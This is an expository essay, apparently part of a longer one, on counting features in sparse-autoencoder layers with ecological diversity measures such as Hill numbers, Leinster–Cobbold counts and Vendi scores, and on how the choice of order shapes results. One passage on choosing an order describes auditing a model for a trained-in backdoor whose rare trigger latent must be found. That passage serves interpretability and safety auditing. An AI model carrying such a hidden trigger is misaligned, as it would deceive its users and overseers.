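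An SAE with too few latents tends to merge correlated features, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging, so a narrower dictionary is not a simple solution. *C²R* (2026) instead adds a training penalty for spreading one feature over several latents, and treats this spreading as the common cause of splitting and absorption.

### Which orders a split affects

Suppose a layer has one feature with a share of 0.5 and 50 features with a share of 0.01 each. The table compares splitting the common feature into ten equal parts with splitting one of the rare ones.

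| Latents | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 51 | 14.1 | 3.9 |
| One rare feature split into ten | 60 | 14.5 | 3.9 |
| The common feature split into ten | 60 | 44.7 | 33.3 |

Splitting either the common feature or a rare one into ten equal parts raises the order-0 count by nine. At order 1, Leinster's chain rule implies that splitting a feature with share s into k equal parts multiplies the count by k^s. For ten parts, the factor is 10^0.5, or 3.2, for the common feature, which has a share of 0.5, and 10^0.01, or 1.02, for a rare feature with a share of 0.01. At order 2, the count is the reciprocal of the sum of squared shares. The common feature contributes 0.25 to the original sum of 0.255, while its ten parts together contribute only 0.025. Splitting it therefore reduces the sum to 0.03 and raises the count by a factor of 8.5.

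The order-2 count is therefore insensitive to rare features but sensitive to the splitting of common ones. A split can also create or remove a reversal, where the layer with the higher count depends on the order. A second layer with 20 equally common features has a count of 20 at every order. Before the common feature splits, the first layer has a higher count than the second at order 0 but a lower one at orders 1 and 2. After the split, its count is higher at all three orders.

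Some evidence suggests that common features are affected most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts latents as redundant if their dictionary directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and finds more redundancy among dominant features. If those features also have the largest shares, their redundancy would raise the order-2 count the most.

### Similarity-sensitive diversity

Ecologists have a related problem, since a forest with ten species of oak is less varied than one with ten unrelated species. In *Measuring diversity* (2012), Leinster and Cobbold proposed a formula that takes the similarity of types into account. Let Zᵢⱼ be the similarity between types i and j, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. The count is

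D(q) = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)), where (Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

The quantity (Zp)ᵢ is the average similarity between type i and a randomly drawn item. If different types have zero similarity, (Zp)ᵢ equals pᵢ, and the formula reduces to Hill's. At order 2, the count is 1/Σ Zᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ.

For the split feature, suppose that the ten parts have some similarity to one another and none to the other 50 latents:

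| Similarity between the parts | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 44.7 | 33.3 |
| 0.49 | 51.8 | 19.2 | 7.1 |
| 0.7 | 51.4 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 51 | 14.1 | 3.9 |

A similarity of 1 undoes the split exactly at every order. Even a similarity of 0.49 removes most of its effect.

The main objection is that the count depends on how one measures similarity. Researchers commonly turn a distance d into a similarity e^(−ud), using a scale u that they choose. Nunes, Alda and colleagues (2020), in *Representational Rényi Heterogeneity*, see no clear way to validate that choice. For three equally common types, each at distance 1 from the others, the count is 1.7 with u = 1 and 2.7 with u = 3. They also object that researchers must define both the categories and the distances before measuring anything. Even so, the formula did better in their comparison than a rival, the functional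 Hill numbers, which could exceed the number of types present.

For latents, the choice of similarity measure can reverse the ranking of two layers at every order. A layer with ten equally common latents and pairwise cosines of 0.3 has a count of 2.7 if similarity is the cosine and 5.5 if it is the squared cosine. A layer with four unrelated, equally common latents has a count of 4 under either measure, so it ranks above the first layer with the cosine and below it with the squared cosine.

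Adjusting for similarity can also overcorrect. In the absorption example, the absorbing latent has a squared cosine of 0.5 with the general one. Using that as the similarity lowers the order-2 count from 1.77 to 1.28, which is below the 1.47 for the two original features.

### Direction or firing

A more basic choice is what to compare. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish the similarity of two latents' directions from the similarity of their activations. For activations h and k, the second is

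E[hk] / √(E[h²] E[k²])

where E is the average over inputs. It is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their activations are always proportional. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the two kinds of similarity can disagree completely, even when the SAE reconstructs its inputs perfectly. One can be 1 while the other is 0.

In their idealised model of splitting, the parts have the same direction, but each fires on a different subset of the inputs, so they never fire together. Direction similarity would therefore count the parts as one feature, while activation similarity would still count them separately.

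Parts of a split feature that never fire together can still have a similarity of 0 when compared by their effects on the model's output. If the output depends linearly on the layer's activations, the measure Suvorikova and colleagues use for these effects equals the activation similarity multiplied by a cosine, and the activation similarity of such parts is 0.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a real pair of latents of this type. They fire in different contexts involving determiners, the class of words that includes "the", but have similar effects on the model's output. Their similarity depends heavily on the measure:

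| What is compared | Cosine | Count if the two latents are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder directions, which determine when a latent fires | 0.21 | 1.66 |
| Dictionary directions | 0.74 | 1.15 |
| Effects on the output | 0.94 | 1.03 |

Here the comparison of effects does not require the latents to fire together, which is why it can give a high value.

### The Vendi score

The Vendi scores are a second family of similarity-sensitive counts, developed in machine learning. Friedman and Dieng introduced the original order-1 score in 2022, and *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) extended it to other orders. For n items, one fills an n-by-n matrix with their pairwise similarities and divides it by n. The eigenvalues of this matrix add up to 1 and replace the shares in Hill's formula. If items of different types have a similarity of 0, the non-zero eigenvalues equal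 the ordinary shares of the types.

For latents with shares pᵢ and similarities Kᵢⱼ, the Vendi score uses the eigenvalues of the matrix with entries √(pᵢpⱼ) Kᵢⱼ. The squares of these eigenvalues sum to Σ pᵢpⱼ Kᵢⱼ², so at order 2 the Vendi score with cosine similarity equals Leinster and Cobbold's count with squared cosine similarity.

The two families differ at other orders. If the ten parts of the split feature have pairwise cosines of 0.7, the Vendi score is 60 at order 0, 25.5 at order 1 and 7.1 at order 2. The order 0 score does not correct for splitting, because it is the rank of the matrix, and ten slightly different directions can span ten dimensions.

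This also changes how the order affects rare types. With ordinary counts, lowering the order always gives rare types more weight. Pasarkar and Dieng computed Vendi scores for simulated shapes of a small molecule, then removed a shape that made up about 1 per cent of the samples. The scores changed significantly at orders 0.5 and 1, but hardly at all at very low or very high orders. Small variations within the common shapes probably produce many small eigenvalues, which hide the loss of a rare shape at very low orders.

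Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of generated images, and order infinity for detecting duplicates. They leave open how to choose the similarity function and how that choice interacts with the order.

### Why the count cannot exceed the number of neurons

Using dictionary directions to measure similarity prevents the count from detecting superposition. Suppose the latents in a layer with N neurons have shares pᵢ and directions dᵢ of length 1. The similarity has to ignore the sign of the cosine, because with signed cosines, three equally common features 120 degrees apart would have an average similarity of zero and therefore an infinite order-2 count. Squaring the cosine avoids this.

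Define the N-by-N matrix

ρ = Σ pᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ

Each dᵢdᵢᵀ has a trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) of 1, so ρ also has trace 1. Multiplying out its square gives

trace(ρ²) = Σ pᵢpⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ)²

which is the sum in Leinster and Cobbold's order-2 formula, so the count is 1/trace(ρ²). The matrix ρ has N eigenvalues, none of them negative, and they add up to 1. The sum of their squares is smallest when all of them equal 1/N, and that minimum is 1/N. The count is therefore at most N, however many latents there are.

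The ceiling applies at every other order too. For the Vendi score with cosine similarity, this is because its matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as ρ, and ρ has only N. For Leinster and Cobbold's count with squared cosine, it follows from a result that Shi and colleagues review. The capacity of a feature with vector wᵢ is

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

and the capacities of all features add up to at most N. If wᵢ is √pᵢ dᵢ, then Cᵢ equals pᵢ/(Zp)ᵢ, and the sum of the capacities is the order-0 count. Higher orders cannot give a higher count.

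Elhage and colleagues had already used this capacity in their toy models, calling it "feature dimensionality". They found, for example, groups of five features arranged as a pentagon in a plane, each with a capacity of 2/5. The similarity-sensitive count for such a group is 2, even though the model represents five features.

In a large dictionary, many small overlaps can together greatly lower the feature count. For example, 21,000 equally common latents with random directions in 512 dimensions have an order-2 count of only about 500, even though the average squared cosine between two latents is just 1/512. These sizes match the numbers of active latents and neurons in Pythia's MLP 1.

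The count can exceed N, the number of neurons, only if small overlaps are shrunk or set to zero. The cosines of the 21,000 random latents are typically about 0.04, so treating everything below 0.3 as zero would bring the count back to 21,000. Another way is to raise the cosine to the fourth power instead of squaring it. Three equally common features at 120 degrees then have an order-2 count of 2.67 instead of 2, and the maximum order-2 count rises to N(N+2)/3, or about 88,000 for 512 neurons.

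A cut-off that sets small similarities to zero can make the Vendi score unusable. Suppose three directions lie in a plane, each 37 degrees from the next. The neighbouring pairs have a cosine of 0.8 and the outer pair has a cosine of 0.28. If we set 0.28 to zero, the similarity matrix has an eigenvalue of −0.13. The Vendi score treats eigenvalues as shares, which can't be negative. Leinster and Cobbold's formula still works because it doesn't use eigenvalues.

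Any cut-off also requires a judgement about why two latents have similar directions. The SAE may have split one feature, or the network may have packed two unrelated features into too few dimensions, and the directions alone do not show which.

### Counts based on firing

Because of the same limit, Bereska and colleagues gave up their eigenvalue method for finding latents that always fire together. They suspected that these latents came from splitting. The rank of ρ and of the neurons' covariance can't exceed N, but the rank of the latents' covariance can, because the autoencoder has a ReLU.

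Counts based on directions and counts based on activations can differ even for a single neuron. Suppose the neuron's activation is 1 when one feature is present, −1 when another is present, and 0 otherwise. An SAE can represent the two features with two latents, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Their directions are opposite, so the squared cosine is 1 and the direction-based count is 1. But the latents never fire together, so their covariance matrix has rank 2. If the features are equally common, a Vendi score based on activation similarity is 2 at every order.

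A count based on activation similarity can therefore exceed N without a cut-off. It would merge latents that always fire together in fixed proportion, which Bereska and colleagues wanted to remove. It would not merge the parts of a split feature in Suvorikova and colleagues' model, because those parts fire on different inputs. A count based on direction similarity would merge the split parts but not the latents that fire together.

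No published study appears to report Leinster and Cobbold's count or a Vendi score, under those names, for an SAE dictionary. Several studies use simpler measures of redundancy. For example, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports the highest cosine similarity between any two dictionary entries, which depends on a single pair and does not account for the features' shares.

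*Beyond SAEs* (2026) groups the entries into clusters in which every pair has a cosine above a cut-off. It reports the fraction of entries that are neither dead nor in a cluster with others, averaged over cut-offs of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. This is close to an order-0 count with a cut-off, except that if a feature splits into ten entries that cluster together, none of them is counted. Counting each cluster as one type would be closer to Leinster and Cobbold's method, and adding up the shares within each cluster would allow counts at every order.

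The closest match is in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which computes the effective rank of ZᵀZ, where Z holds every latent's activation on every input. Under Roy and Vetterli's definition, this equals the order-1 Vendi score when similarity is measured between latents' activations and each latent is weighted by its share of squared activation. The paper uses it to compare how diversely autoencoders use their latents. One of them, MP-SAE, chooses latents one at a time and can keep several with closely aligned directions if they do not fire on the same input. The effective rank counts such latents separately, whether they are distinct features or parts of one that has split.

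## Whether any order is the right one

Leinster and Cobbold's formula and the Vendi scores account for similarity between latents, but both still require the researcher to choose an order. Ecologists have argued for decades about whether one order is better than the rest, and one of them doubted that diversity was worth measuring at all.

### Hurlbert's objection

In *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* (1971), Hurlbert proposed that ecologists abandon the term "species diversity" because they had defined it in so many ways that it conveyed only "something to do with community structure". A diversity index has to weigh the number of species against how evenly individuals are spread among them, and Hurlbert saw no objective way to do this, because nobody had settled what the index was supposed to measure. Information theory did not help, because ecologists had borrowed Shannon's entropy through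 an analogy between letters on a page and individuals in a community, without explaining what bits per individual meant for the individuals.

Hurlbert wanted to replace diversity indices with quantities that had a stated meaning. One was the probability that two individuals that meet at random belong to different species. In a large community this is 1 − Σ pᵢ², the Gini–Simpson index, and it matters to an insect that has to find its host plant among other plants. Another was the expected number of species among n individuals, which is the average number of species a predator would meet in n encounters.

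For 2, 10 and 100 equally common species, the encounter probability is 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99. Jost treats this flattening as a defect in a measure of diversity, but Hurlbert concluded from it that once a community has a moderate number of species, adding many more makes little difference to an animal living there. The two views are compatible because Jost is concerned with the number of species and Hurlbert with the chance of an encounter. Hurlbert derived the order-2 count, 1/Σ pᵢ², as a convenient way to express the encounter probability, and hoped nobody would call it a diversity index.

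Jost replied that diversity is a meaningful concept, which ecologists had confused with the indices they used to measure it. Converting the indices to effective numbers makes those of the same order give the same count, but different orders can still give different counts. Tuomisto presents Hurlbert's complaint alongside Hill's 1973 paper, in which Hill called for a logically coherent definition of diversity. Hill proposed a family of counts without choosing one as the best.

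Hurlbert's expected number of species can be calculated from that family. Leinster gives a formula for the expected number of types in m random draws, with replacement, that uses only the counts at whole-number orders up to m. For three draws it is

3 − 3/D(2) + 1/D(3)²

For three latents with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this gives 3 − 1.14 + 0.16, or 2.02 distinct latents.

Hurlbert also distinguished a species' abundance from its importance. Some ecologists had criticised Shannon's index for neglecting rare species that might play a large part in the ecosystem. Hurlbert compared this to criticising a tree's weight for neglecting its leaves. He proposed measuring a species' importance by imagining its removal and adding up the resulting changes in the productivity of every species. By this definition, the fungus that causes chestnut blight is important in the forests of the eastern United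 States, although its own productivity is very low.

Interpretability researchers measure a latent's effect by switching it off and recording the change in the model's output. A latent with a tiny share of activation may have a large effect. Lowering the order is a poor way to allow for this, because it gives more weight to all rare latents, including those with no effect. A researcher who wants to count important features should instead compute the shares from the latents' measured effects.

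### What Leinster's theorem leaves open

One can also start from the properties that a count should have, and work out which formulas have them. Leinster proves a theorem of this kind for measures that depend only on the list of shares. It requires six properties:

- The sequence in which the features are listed makes no difference.
- A feature with a share of zero makes no difference.
- Small changes in the shares of the features present change the count only slightly.
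- A single feature has a count of 1.
- Combining n equally weighted copies of a list, with no features in common, multiplies the count by n.
- If the features fall into groups with fixed totals, replacing a group by one with an equal or higher count never lowers the count of the whole.

Every measure with these properties is D(q) for some order q. Requiring the count to be highest when all shares are equal excludes the negative orders but leaves every order from 0 to infinity. Leinster calls q a "viewpoint parameter" and regards no viewpoint as right or wrong.

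The theorem still excludes many measures, including some compromises between orders. Jha and Reagen's eDim, which combines the order-1 and order-2 counts, lacks the copying property. If the two counts are 5 and 2, eDim is 2.6. Two separate copies of the same list have counts of 10 and 4, which gives an eDim of 5.5 rather than the 5.2 that doubling would give.

The plain average of the order-0 and order-2 counts has the first five properties but not the last. Suppose one feature holds 90 per cent of a layer's total and a group of 18 holds the rest. If the group's order-2 count is 1.2, its average is (18 + 1.2)/2, or 9.6. Replacing the group with ten equally common features raises the group's average to 10 but lowers the layer's from 10.1 to 6.1.

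The theorem binds only someone who accepts all six properties, and the copying property is doubtful for latents that come from splitting.

### The case for order 1

Jost prefers order 1 because it weighs each type exactly by its frequency, while lower orders disproportionately favour rare types and higher orders disproportionately favour common ones. Jost thinks biologists would have discovered this measure even without information theory.

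Some ways of writing the formula make order 1 the only order that weights each type by its share, but Leinster's does not. Leinster describes the count as an average of the types' rarities, where a type's rarity is 1 divided by its share. Order 0 uses the arithmetic mean, order 1 the geometric mean and order 2 the harmonic mean, and all three weight each type by its share.

What is special about order 1 appears when we divide the features into groups. At any order, the count of the whole layer is the count of the group totals multiplied by an average of the groups' own counts. In that average, the weight of a group with total w is proportional to w^q. For two groups with totals of 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are:

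| Order | Weight of the large group | Weight of the small group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ½ | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.012 |

Only at order 1 do the weights match the totals. A theorem by Dmitry Faddeev, which Leinster proves in a slightly different form, shows how strong this property is. Apart from a constant factor, Shannon entropy is the only continuous measure that obeys the order-1 chain rule. So Jost's preference has a precise basis for anyone who wants to break a count down by group. (Order 1 also has an advantage when communities have unequal weights.)

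Bereska and colleagues choose order 1 based on a different list of five properties. They write that only Shannon entropy, up to a constant factor, has all five, which would make its exponential the principled way to count features. The table shows which of these properties hold at each of three orders. It also includes the chain rule, which is not on their list.

| Property | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
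|---|---|---|---|
| The logarithm of the count is the shortest average code length | no | yes | no |
| The logarithms add for independent sets | yes | yes | yes |
| Small changes in the shares have small effects | no | yes | yes |
| Equal shares give the maximum | yes | yes | yes |
| Adding a feature always raises the count | yes | no | no |
| *Order-1 chain rule* | no | yes | no |

No order has all five of the listed properties.

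Additivity doesn't single out Shannon entropy, because the Rényi entropies of other orders are additive too. According to Leinster, Rényi introduced them in 1961 partly to show this. Additivity is also an odd requirement for a layer, because it concerns combinations of features, while the researcher is counting individual latents. Suppose every image contains one of eight shapes and, independently, one of three colours, all equally common. The entropies add to ln 8 + ln 3, or ln 24, because there are 24 combinations. But an autoencoder with one latent for each shape and each colour has 11 latents. If shapes and colours each receive half of the activation, the order-1 count is 9.8 rather than 24.

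Adding a feature does not always raise the order-1 count. If a new feature with a share of 90 per cent joins 100 equally common features, whose shares shrink to fit, the order-1 count falls from 100 to 2.2 and the order-2 count falls from 100 to 1.2. For these 100 features, a new one raises the order-1 count only if its share is below about 2.7 per cent.

No continuous measure that ignores absent features can always rise when a feature is added. As the new feature's share approaches 1, the count must approach that of a single feature, however many features the layer had before. But at every order from 0 upwards, a layer with more features does have a higher count than a layer with fewer if the features within each layer have equal shares.

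That leaves the code-length property, which does single out Shannon entropy, but it does so without help from the other four. It also assumes that the average length of a codeword is the right cost. Suppose the codeword for feature i has ℓᵢ bits. Codewords that can be told apart must satisfy Σ 2^(−ℓᵢ) ≤ 1. If the cost of a codeword doubles with each additional bit, the quantity to minimise is Σ pᵢ2^ℓᵢ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

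(Σ √pᵢ)² ≤ (Σ pᵢ2^ℓᵢ) × (Σ 2^(−ℓᵢ)) ≤ Σ pᵢ2^ℓᵢ

The left-hand side is the order-½ count. A code can reach this minimum, apart from rounding lengths to whole bits. So even a coding argument leads to order 1 only for one particular measure of code length.

### From code length to neurons

Bereska and colleagues also rely on code length when they interpret F, their order-1 count, as a minimum number of neurons. The source coding theorem gives a number of bits, and it is not obvious how to convert bits into neurons.

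Identifying one randomly drawn feature out of eight equally common ones takes three bits, which three on/off neurons could carry. Giving each feature its own neuron takes eight neurons. F is also 8, but it matches the neuron count only because the features are equally common.

Now suppose that one feature has a share of 0.5 and 1,000 others have 0.0005 each, so F is 63. A layer with 63 neurons, one for each of the 63 most common features, would have none for the other 938, which hold 47 per cent of the total. In a code, short codewords for common features can make up for long ones for rare features, but a layer has the same number of neurons for every input.

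Changing the order wouldn't make the count a reliable measure of how many neurons are needed, because that number doesn't depend on the shares alone. Three features at 120 degrees to one another have a count of 3 at every order, whether they are present one at a time or always together at equal strength, but two neurons can represent them only when they are present one at a time. Calculating the minimum number of neurons would also require knowing which features are present together and how much interference the network can tolerate.

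Hurlbert's question about what bits per individual mean also applies to neural networks. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty, writing that they measure the effective alphabet size of a network's internal channel instead of counting distinct computational primitives. That description fits the mathematics better than describing the measure as a minimum number of neurons.

### Choosing an order for a task

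Researchers who know what they need the count for can often choose the order accordingly. For example, if five latents in a layer share half of the activation equally and 45 others share the other half equally, the count is 50 at order 0, 30 at order 1 and 18 at order 2. Each count is useful for a different task.

Order 0 suits tasks in which a rare feature matters as much as a common one. Suppose an auditor suspects that someone has trained a backdoor into a model, so that an unusual phrase triggers harmful behaviour. A latent that responds to the phrase might account for a millionth of the activation, but the auditor still has to inspect it. The order-0 count is the number of latents to inspect, which is about 21,000 in Pythia's MLP 1. An auditor who relied on the reported F of 5,600 would plan for only about a quarter of them. The sample may also miss rare latents, so finding nothing would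 not prove that the model is safe.

If the auditor has an earlier version of the model and a dictionary shared by both versions, comparing the lists of active latents is better than comparing the counts. One latent may disappear and another appear without changing the count at order 0.

Order 1 suits questions about how widely a layer spreads its activation, especially when the researcher wants to know which latents are responsible for a change. Suppose that the 45 latents in the example respond to computer code and the other five to grammar. The entropy breaks down as

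ln 30 = ln 2 + ½ ln 45 + ½ ln 5

If fine-tuning doubles the number of code latents, but the group's total activation stays the same and is still split equally among them, the entropy rises by ½ ln 2 and the count rises from 30 to 42. The whole increase comes from the code group. At other orders, a group's influence on the count does not match its share of activation, so the breakdown is harder to interpret.

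Order 2 helps show whether a few features dominate. Suppose a researcher has time to study only twelve latents and wants to know whether they could give a fair picture of a layer. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the k largest shares add up to at most √(k/D(2)). If the order-2 count is 480, any twelve latents hold at most √(12/480), or 16 per cent, of the activation, so the researcher would leave most of it unstudied. An order-1 count of 480 would not guarantee this, because a layer with that count can still have one latent with half of the activation.

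For some questions, no order is suitable. For example, adding up the shares from the largest down gives the number of latents that hold 90 per cent of the activation. In the 50-latent example that number is 41, made up of the five grammar latents and 36 of the code latents. Hurlbert recommended quantities of this kind, whose meaning doesn't depend on a theory of diversity.

### Reporting the whole profile

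Leinster warns that with so many measures available, a scientist may consciously or unconsciously choose the one that best supports the desired conclusion. Leinster suggests plotting the whole diversity profile instead, and quotes the ecologist E. C. Pielou, who thought it a superstition that any one index could give a full understanding of a community.

Once the shares are known, a laptop can compute a profile of twenty orders for a dictionary of 32,768 latents in well under a second, since this requires about 650,000 powers. Using the profiles is harder. The 18 blocks and residual-stream positions of Pythia-70M would give 18 curves to compare. Curves that cross don't provide a ranking, and the left-hand end of each curve is the most sensitive to features missing from the sample. A researcher who wants to relate feature counts to a model's accuracy usually needs one number per model. Testing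 the relation separately at every order would increase the chance of a false positive, unless the researcher corrects for the number of tests.

An author's choice of order can decide the result. In Ellingsen's seabed survey, at least 44 per cent of the pairs of sites have crossing profiles, so an author could make either site in such a pair the more diverse one by choosing the order. For a pair whose profiles do not cross, the choice affects only the size of the difference. A field-wide rule to use order 1 would stop authors from choosing the order, but readers would not see which profiles cross.

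Fixing the order would not prevent selective reporting in general either. Leinster adapts an example from Jost in which an oil company plans to destroy all wildlife on half of a group of 16 islands. The islands are the same size, have no species in common, and each have an order-1 count of 4. The count for the whole group would fall by half, from 64 to 32. Shannon entropy is the logarithm of this count, and ln 32 is 83 per cent of ln 64. The company's lawyers can therefore say that 83 per cent of the diversity will survive, while the environmentalists' lawyers can say that the threatened islands hold 83 per cent of it, even though both sides use order 1. With autoencoders, researchers can also choose the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty and the definition of a share.

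Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021), in *A conceptual guide to measuring species diversity*, treat the choice of order as unavoidable, since researchers have to decide how sensitive the measure should be to rare species. They recommend then comparing samples of equal coverage. For feature counts, authors could name the task and the order before computing anything, use that order for their main test, and plot the full profile beside it. If they also publish the shares, a reader with a different task can compute the count at another order.
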